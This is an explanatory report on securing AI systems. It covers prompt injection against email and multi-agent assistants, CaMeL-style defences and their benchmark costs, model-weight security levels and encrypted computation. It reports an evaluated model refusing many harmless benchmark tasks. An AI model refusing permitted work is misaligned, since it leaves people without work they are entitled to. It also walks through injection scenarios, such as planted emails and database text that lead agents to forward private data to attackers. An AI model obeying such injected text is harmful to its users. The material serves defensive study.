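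Another measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts it at 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons to GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, unless the company noticed and closed the account first.

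## An AI agent that reads untrusted text

Fable 5's filters guard against users who make harmful requests. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, also faces attackers who never talk to it directly. Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and send messages. A stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward the latest bank statement to the stranger's address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant may follow that instruction as if the user had written it. This attack, called prompt injection, differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

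### Why models mix up data and instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Nothing in that process separates commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Training the model to prioritize the user's instructions, or putting markers around the email, only makes the model less likely to obey commands in the email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection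 may never be fully fixed.

A user's own request can make it unclear which instructions the assistant should follow. Someone who says "do whatever Alice's email asks", for example, wants the assistant to take instructions from an email. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that attacks succeed much more often on requests like this than on requests that name the action. They also report that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that try to make the model or a filter resist injected instructions.

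Official advice therefore focuses on limiting what a deceived agent can do. David C tells developers to assume that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and not to use a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It warns that a phishing email could get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. It advises organizations never to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Giving an assistant access to a whole mailbox would usually go against this advice. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by December 18.

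### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL handles a request similar to "Find Bob's address in Alice's last email and send him the budget."

1. A language model called the planner receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program: fetch Alice's last email, extract Bob's address, open the budget, and send it to that address. At this point, no model has read the email.
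2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, and the planner never receives the text.
3. A second language model reads the email and returns an address. This quarantined model has no tools, so it can't forward a bank statement even if the email persuades it to try.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, for example, and only the finance team may read the budget. A value that the program calculates from other values inherits their records.
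5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the planned action and the records and either allows or blocks it.

Separating the two models isn't enough. The attacker could leave the plan alone and write that Bob has a new address, which is really the attacker's. The plan would then run as the user intended, except that it would send the budget to the attacker. A policy that allows only the finance team to receive the budget would block this.

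The full guarantee is as follows.

| Part | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Property | The assistant takes only actions that are in a plan based on the user's request, and only if the policies allow them |
| Attacker's goal | An action outside the plan, or one that the policies forbid |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the models, the plan and the policies |
| Attacker's access | The text of emails, web pages and other untrusted sources |
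| Attacker's resources | Unlimited time and computing power |
| Assumptions | The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the interpreter keeps correct records |

The guarantee is information-theoretic, because the attacker's words never reach the planner. It doesn't require either model to recognise an attack.

The last assumption doesn't fully hold for the existing software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw that Garby and colleagues found. For example, a program might send a file to one of two addresses, depending on what an email says. If both addresses come from the user, the interpreter may record the choice as trusted even though the email determined it. Garby and colleagues also found that when CaMeL retries a plan that a policy blocked, the pattern of failures can leak information. Programmers can probably fix both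 flaws, but until they do, the guarantee applies to the design and not to every program the software runs.

### What an attacker can still do

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the assistant's output is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email about an invoice, the quarantined model may report a false account number, and the user may pay the attacker. CaMeL would still have worked as designed, because the plan included showing the user a summary. Limiting the quarantined model's answer to an address or a date gives an attacker fewer ways to deceive the user, but a summary has to be free text.

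An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the plan is to accept a meeting when the email proposes a Tuesday and decline it otherwise, whoever writes the email controls the answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because the user's request already allowed for both outcomes. Researchers have defined a stricter property, under which changing untrusted text has no effect on what the agent does. An assistant with that property couldn't base its answer on the proposed date.

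The protection these policies give depends on how well people write them. If a policy allows the assistant to send the budget to anyone in the address book, an attacker who has been added to the address book can receive it. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

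Stricter policies block more legitimate work. The software can ask the user to approve blocked actions, but the guarantee then depends on the user reading each request carefully. If 49 out of 50 requests are harmless, the user may stop reading them and approve the harmful one too.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check each action just before it happens. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take, and a standard verification tool searches for one that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to write a better plan.

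This allows rules about the order of events. A company's security team could require an agent to have approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, or to close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeL alone might not detect a missing approval until the last step, after a long and expensive investigation.

The check can't use facts known only once the plan runs. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would reject the plan to email Bob every time, even if Alice gave his real address. CaMeL's own policies still have to enforce any rule that depends on the actual address when the plan runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, which can make it reject safe plans.

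### When agents instruct other agents

Many systems now have one agent that divides a task among several others, and protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents. A user asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first agent got the information from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The summary still contained an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database.

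The first two agents followed their plans exactly. But the messaging agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its planner treated the attacker's text as if it came from the user. The agent sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text affect an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass on what they find, which is usually the reason for having several agents. It doesn't show that every request is vulnerable.

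Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything in it that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. In the example, the messaging agent's instructions would be to send the attached text to the attached recipient, and the attacker's words would stay in the attachment. Language models don't separate instructions from data the way databases do, so multi-CaMeL enforces the separation outside the model.

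### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a meeting, and 35 attacker goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each workplace's tools among several agents. Without CaMeL, models completed 71.7% of tasks on average in the divided version and 71.0% in the original, so the tasks were about equally hard. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that models completed without an attack. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded when the agents had no added defence.

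| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. It may have refused them because AgentDojo resembles an attack. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

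GPT-5.5 lost 13 to 21 percentage points for no measurable benefit in the test, since no attack succeeded against it anyway. But the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model. The evidence for GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero comes only from tests, unlike the evidence for multi-CaMeL's.

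Better models seem to lose less, but the pattern isn't consistent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5 points but Fable 5's by 21, more than the 17 points the much older GPT-4.1 lost. These tests ran without policies, so they measure only the loss from fixing the plan in advance. Policies would block some further tasks.

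*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of utility with CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with programmable rules, let 24 through and also completed 59. SecureClaw lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, which probably explains much of its difference from CaMeL.

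The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because a rival team adapted it for the test and small details of the setup matter a lot. For example, CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. Still, it seems safe to conclude that CaMeL substantially reduces performance with most models.

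Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planner had to commit to a plan too early. When a search for a file turns up only a link to it, an ordinary agent can open the link, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already covered that case. "Do whatever Alice's email asks" is the extreme case, because the planner can't specify an action that is described only in the email. Ma and colleagues found that requests like this are also the most vulnerable, so some of CaMeL's security comes from not being able to carry out the most dangerous requests.

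### Added tokens and delay

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

The delay can be much worse. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task under attack with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, roughly ten to a hundred times as long as with no defence. Using three times as many tokens wouldn't normally cause such a delay, but the two papers tested different models, and retries may add to the time. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, and notes that CaMeL's programs are usually longer than an ordinary agent's tool calls.

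Long plans are an even greater problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to such agents, whose planner has to prepare for every window and menu that might appear. On 17 tasks, output tokens rose from about 13,000 to 456,000, probably in part because the defended agent was allowed five attempts per task. Adding a check against fake elements on the screen nearly tripled the input tokens.

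Less restrictive designs can be faster. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), agents with Progent took 1.2 times as long on AgentDojo as undefended agents, and agents with Drift, another system that limits an agent's actions, took 7.3 times as long. A two-minute delay hardly matters for a report that runs overnight, but it would make an assistant tiresome to use for quick replies.

### Never combining all three powers

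A simpler approach is to limit an agent's access. The software developer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the user's secrets and send them out. Meta's "rule of two", as Poireault reports it, allows an agent at most two of the three in any session without human approval.

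The rule adds almost no tokens or delay, and it protects as strongly as CaMeL against misuse of any power the agent lacks. An assistant that can't send data out can't leak a bank statement, whatever instructions an email contains. However, developers have to count every way the agent can send data out, including web requests, because a web address can carry data.

Fogel warned that the rule isn't a complete defence and that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three. An agent that can't send data out could still harm the user by giving them a false account number or, if it has permission, deleting files. The limit also applies to each session separately, so an instruction that the agent saves to memory in one session might take effect in another, where the agent has different powers.

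The following table shows what an email assistant gives up under each design.

| Design | Work it gives up | What a malicious email can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| No untrusted text | Reading email from strangers | Nothing directly, though a trusted colleague may forward it |
| No private data | Replies that use old emails, files or the calendar | An embarrassing or false reply in the user's name |
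| No outside communication | Sending messages without the user's approval | A false summary or a misleading draft |
| CaMeL with suitable policies | Tasks in which an email decides what to do next | A false summary, or a choice between steps already in the plan |

Removing the power to send is probably the best choice for someone who mainly wants summaries. The assistant can still write drafts, and the only inconvenience is that the user has to press "send". CaMeL makes more sense for work that needs all three powers but follows a predictable pattern, such as sending each customer the right invoice. Neither design suits an assistant that is supposed to handle whatever arrives in someone's inbox without supervision.

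David C recommends a related rule, under which a model that processes someone's text drops to the privileges that person would have. An assistant could use every tool while following the user's instructions but lose access to the user's files once it opens a stranger's email. The assistant can do more useful work this way than under a permanent restriction, but the software must track whose text the model has read, and one email from a stranger could disable the assistant for the rest of the session.

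Something outside the model must enforce all of these rules, because a deceived model can't be relied on to restrict itself. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses the core of an operating system to enforce them. The agent runs in a sealed compartment and can call only the functions that its permissions cover. One test replaces the agent with a script that simulates an attacker having full control of it, the situation David C tells developers to plan for. Such permissions can keep an email assistant away from the payroll system. But if the assistant may both open the budget and send email, permissions by themselves don't prevent it from sending the budget to a stranger. Preventing that requires a record of where the data came from and who may read it.

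## Protecting model weights and user data from state attackers

Filters, misuse monitoring and limits on an agent's tools usually run on the developer's servers, alongside the model. Someone who copies the model's weights (its parameters) can run it elsewhere without those safeguards. User data is also exposed, because the server operator can normally read users' prompts. State intelligence services are the most capable attackers who might want the weights or the prompts.

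### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it for less than $5 per million tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but that is easier to steal than the weights, and the weights may reveal it.

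Once someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't see what the thief does with the copy, close the thief's account or install a better filter. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, so the copy includes that safeguard, but the thief can remove it with a little further training. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have the restricted Mythos 5, because they are the same model.

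Nobody can undo a theft once copies spread. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Some customers want a local copy of a model for legitimate reasons. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sharing data with its developer. It adds that this limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

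### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
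|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
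| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

These levels resemble security guarantees, but they don't quantify the chance of stopping an attack. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers that level covers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers SL5 covers. The security measures for each level come from expert judgment. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The levels are still useful because a company that uses them has to specify which attackers its weights are secure against.

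They also avoid a problem with measuring security by the cost of an attack. Suppose a flaw that gives control of a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy. A criminal has to pay that to attack, but an intelligence service may already own the flaw and can use it many times. RAND therefore warns that the full cost of an attack overstates what one more attack would cost a state.

Extra layers of security help much less if they can fail together, for example because one bribed administrator can switch off four of them.

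RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A company has a much harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against it.

### The cost of the top level

At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even authorized staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room. The company has to verify key hardware mathematically, buy from very few suppliers and protect its executives personally. If a critical system fails, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault, so customers may have to wait. Because timing differences can leak information, RAND also requires every answer to take the same time to compute, which would make quick answers as slow as the slowest.

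RAND expects the loss of productivity to start below SL5. Its experts disagreed about whether a company should cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Better software can reduce the conflict between security and productivity by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model.

Another debated defense is to limit how fast data can leave a server. Weights take up terabytes, far more than the text a server normally sends. A server that handles 1,000 conversations at 50 tokens per second sends about 200 kilobytes per second. If hardware enforced that limit, a thief would need almost four months to copy a two-terabyte model through one server, even with no other traffic. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could take a different part of the model from each and finish in less than three hours. The limit therefore works well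 for research machines but less well for a popular chatbot, which runs on many servers.

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to work out how to reach it. Its members include decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and national security officials, and number more than 50, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for buildings, hardware and staff that companies have to plan years ahead. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029.

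One of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is whether a company could still train a model across several sites. If the company can't secure the network connections between them, it would have to move large amounts of data on physical media such as disks. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, and in ordinary training the machines exchange data at every step. Couriers couldn't carry disks between sites that often, so the company would have to train at one site or find a method that needs far fewer exchanges.

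Isolating the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train them, which a state with enough computers could use to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a spy can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### What developers promise in 2026

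Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its current security standard is ASL-3. Under its May 2025 policy, this standard required the weights to be highly protected against non-state attackers. It did not cover state hackers who singled out the company. That month, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders and any employees working for a state. ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because SL3 covers insider threats.

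Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This argument is reasonable for amateurs who want help with weapons, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants the model for itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists or automate AI research, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so alone. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the highest security levels might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's statement about SL5. It also argues that if careful developers pause to improve their safeguards while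 others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

That argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, since a thief can steal the least protected one. It is weaker for the company with the best model, because a thief who stole from anyone else would get a less capable model. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it clearly leads in highly capable models and no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety.

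In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built small prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its researchers, though it gave no figures, and it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon. It had done less on physical security. It still says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

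In August, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights of Astra, then an unreleased model, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company couldn't rule out that Astra could break into many well-defended systems without human help. The announcement lists measures but doesn't name the attackers they should stop, so outsiders can't place them on RAND's scale.

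Neither company claims to have reached SL5, and they may need it before they get there. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the SL5 Task Force's target. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner and warns that AI will also strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

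The US government has also started working on standards. NIST (2026) held a workshop in July with talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a NIST draft that compares the threats to AI data centers with existing defences.

### Hiding users' data from the operator

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the server normally has to decrypt it before the model can answer. At that point, the operator's staff can read it, and so can a state that breaks in or legally compels the operator to hand it over.

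A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to hide computation from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software running on it. If the device accepts the statement, it encrypts the prompt so that only that software can read it. The user has to trust the chip's maker, the software in the protected area and whoever checked that software.

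The same hardware can protect weights from a cloud company's staff or from hackers who have taken over the rest of the machine. RAND includes this in SL4, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for production. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a study of using it throughout its model research as a possible project, but chose other projects (*Previous goals*, 2026).

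Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware, because the server never decrypts the data. Suppose a user wants a server to add 20 and 15 without learning either number. The user adds a secret random number to each, say 300 and 500, and sends 320 and 515. The server returns 835, and the user subtracts 800 to get 35. Fully homomorphic encryption allows multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run a neural network. Its security usually depends on lattice problems being hard, so the guarantee is computational.

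A third method, secure multi-party computation, splits the data among several servers so that no single server's part reveals anything about the data. The servers exchange messages to compute the answer together.

| | Trusted execution environment | Homomorphic encryption | Secure multi-party computation with three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user trusts | The chip maker, the software, and anyone who can touch the machine | Nobody at the server, for secrecy | At least two of the three servers not to share data |
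| What the operator learns | The size and timing of messages | The size and timing of messages | The size and timing of messages |
| Does it show that the right program ran? | Yes, if the attestation is genuine | No, this needs a separate proof | Only in versions that check for cheating |
| What would break it | A flaw in the chip or software, or physical tampering | A fast way to solve the underlying problems | Servers that secretly cooperate |

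The methods differ greatly in speed. Inside a trusted execution environment, the chip still computes on unencrypted data, so most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out.

Fully homomorphic encryption replaces each number with a much larger encrypted object, so every addition and multiplication takes far more work. In secure multi-party computation, the servers must exchange messages throughout the calculation. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so these overheads make both methods far slower than ordinary computation.

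Encrypted computation can still work for small tasks that aren't urgent, such as calculating a risk score from a patient's genetic data. For a large language model, a trusted execution environment is the only one of the three that most users would tolerate.

Hiding prompts also makes misuse harder to detect. A filter inside a trusted execution environment can still block a harmful request. Anthropic also looks for patterns across conversations with Fable 5, but an operator can't do this when prompts are hidden unless the protected software passes the conversations on. Under homomorphic encryption, even the filter's verdict is encrypted, so only the user can read it. None of these methods limits what a trained model's answers reveal about its training data; differential privacy is designed for that.

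### Physical attacks on protected chips

The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* lists several gaps between current AI chips and SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and check code. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from extracting data by combining individually permitted operations. Finally, the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, such as attaching equipment between a processor and its memory.

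This exclusion removes much of the protection users might expect from the technology, because the operator owns the building and so has the easiest physical access of any attacker. The remaining guarantee covers only remote hackers and staff who can't touch the hardware unobserved. It is valuable if the user trusts the data center's guards and the operator's management, but offers little protection if a state can order the operator to cooperate or send its own agents into the building.

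Guards, cameras and sealed equipment can restore some of the protection, so RAND combines protected chips with physical security at SL4. Users must then trust the people guarding the chip rather than the chip itself, and attestation cannot show whether those people did their job.

### When attackers become more capable

RAND defines its levels by the attackers a company can withstand, so a company can drop a level without changing anything. For example, RAND expects SL4's attackers to have, among other resources, large stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker). If criminals can get such stocks too, a company will need some of SL4's measures just to remain at SL3. Other attacks, such as armed break-ins, don't get much easier with better software.

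AI has made this a practical concern. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had autonomously found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

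Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A company that had timed its security upgrades to the trend would have been about seven months late.

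The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organizations, including some with access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was more than three times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the increase may be due to more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model was much better at finding problems.

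Some security professionals thought the reaction was exaggerated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, who called the model a real advance but saw little evidence of how it would change actual attacks. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct such models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Both articles appeared in May, three months before OpenAI warned about Astra, a model that might not need such help.

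Less skilled attackers may gain the most from AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes from cases of actual misuse, which involved weaker models than Mythos, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. But AI can't give an individual an intelligence service's recruited insiders or its ability to intercept hardware deliveries.

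Defenders use the same models as attackers. Epoch AI cites a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw they fix is useless to every attacker. But a fix helps only after people install it. RAND describes a break-in at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, organizations will have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

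AI companies can patch software, but they have to replace processors that can't resist physical tampering and data centers that weren't designed for isolation. Replacing them takes years, while the best models' hacking ability improves noticeably within months.

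## Setting targets for accuracy, speed, privacy and security together

Nearly every strong defence makes a system worse at something its owner wants. VaultGemma's private training left it with less general knowledge, CaMeL agents finish fewer tasks, and isolated networks slow an AI company's own researchers. Theorems can show that some of this loss is unavoidable, but whether to accept it depends on how likely and how serious the harms from an attack are.

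A company can make the decision in five steps.

1. List the harms that matter, who might cause them, how often, and who would bear the cost.
2. Set a minimum level for usefulness and for anything else that must not fail, such as the secrecy of customers' records.
3. Discard every option that misses a minimum, and every option that is worse than some other option on all counts.
4. Choose among the remaining options by comparing their total costs.
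5. Write down what the system promises, against which attackers, and when somebody will check that the promise still holds.

### A fraud detector

Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent payments (all figures here are invented). Criminals who have studied the model get past it in 60% of attempts, and each success costs the bank $50,000. Engineers can harden the model by training it on disguised fraud. This cuts the criminals' success rate to 20%, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary payments by two percentage points, which costs the bank $2 million a year in blocked customers and missed routine fraud.

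Hardening prevents 40% of attempts from succeeding, so it saves an average of $20,000 per attempt. It pays for itself if

attempts per year > $2,000,000 / $20,000 = 100.

The bank may not know how many attempts there are, because it only hears about the ones somebody notices. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions to put an upper limit on the share that are attacks. This works well only when attacks are frequent. If 200 of the bank's ten million yearly payments are attacks, the rate is one in 50,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the bank would have to check about 150,000 payments and find no attacks.

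Suppose the bank also wants to share the detector with partner banks, so it requires differential privacy with an ε of at most 2 for each customer. Private training lowers the ordinary detector's accuracy by one point and the hardened detector's by two. The gap between them grows to three points, or $3 million a year, and hardening now saves money only above 150 attempts. Two defences together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate reductions, so the bank has to measure the combination.

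The bank also needs a decision within 100 milliseconds for 99% of payments, because customers are waiting at the till. Its engineers propose five options, all of which use private training.

| Option | Accuracy | Delay | Attack success | Extra yearly cost, before fraud losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 95% | 40 ms | 60% | $0 | Kept |
| Ordinary detector, with phone checks on large payments | 95% | 40 ms | 30% | $1.2 million | Kept |
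| Hardened detector | 92% | 40 ms | 20% | $3 million | Kept |
| Three different detectors that vote | 91% | 90 ms | 35% | $4 million | Worse than the hardened detector on every count |
| Hardened detector that votes on 50 noisy copies | 91% | 400 ms | 15% | $4 million | Too slow |

The bank can use phone checks only because its delay limit doesn't cover every payment. A check can hold up a payment for an hour, but fewer than 1% of payments get one.

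Adding the expected losses from fraud gives the total cost of each remaining option. The ordinary detector is cheapest below 80 attempts a year, the hardened detector is cheapest above 360, and phone checks are cheapest in between. At 200 attempts, the hardened detector is better than the ordinary one, but comparing only those two would miss the best option, phone checks.

### When the attackers adapt

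These calculations assume that criminals carry on as before, but they might learn to get around the hardening, raising their success rate from 20% to 45%, or they might give up. Suppose an attempt costs them $8,000 to prepare and a success earns them $30,000, with the rest of the bank's $50,000 loss going to investigations and repairs. Each attempt then brings in an average of $9,000 against phone checks and $6,000 against the hardened detector, which is less than the attempt costs. Vassilev advises defenders to aim for this result by making attacks cost more than they yield.

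The table shows the bank's total yearly cost if criminals would otherwise make 200 attempts.

| Option | Criminals don't react | They learn to beat the hardening | They give up on the hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | $6.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Phone checks | $4.2 million | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Hardened detector | $5.0 million | $7.5 million | $3.0 million |

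Hardening is the worst option if the criminals learn and the best if they give up, and the bank can't know in advance which they will do. Phone checks are a reasonable first choice because they are never the worst option here, although criminals may learn to beat them too, such as by imitating customers' voices. Criminals who give up may move to another bank, so the first bank's saving may overstate the benefit to everyone else.

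The bank might then promise that ε is at most 2, that 99% of payments get a decision within 100 milliseconds, and that hired testers succeed in at most 35% of attempts. It could review the promise after six months, or earlier if it sees more than 30 attempts in a month or if testers succeed more than 35% of the time. The bank can prove that it meets the limit on ε, but it has only test results to support the 35% limit.

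### Minimums, rankings and weighted sums

The bank used fixed minimums to eliminate options and then a weighted sum to choose among the rest. Either method alone can lead to bad decisions, and so can ranking the goals in strict order of priority.

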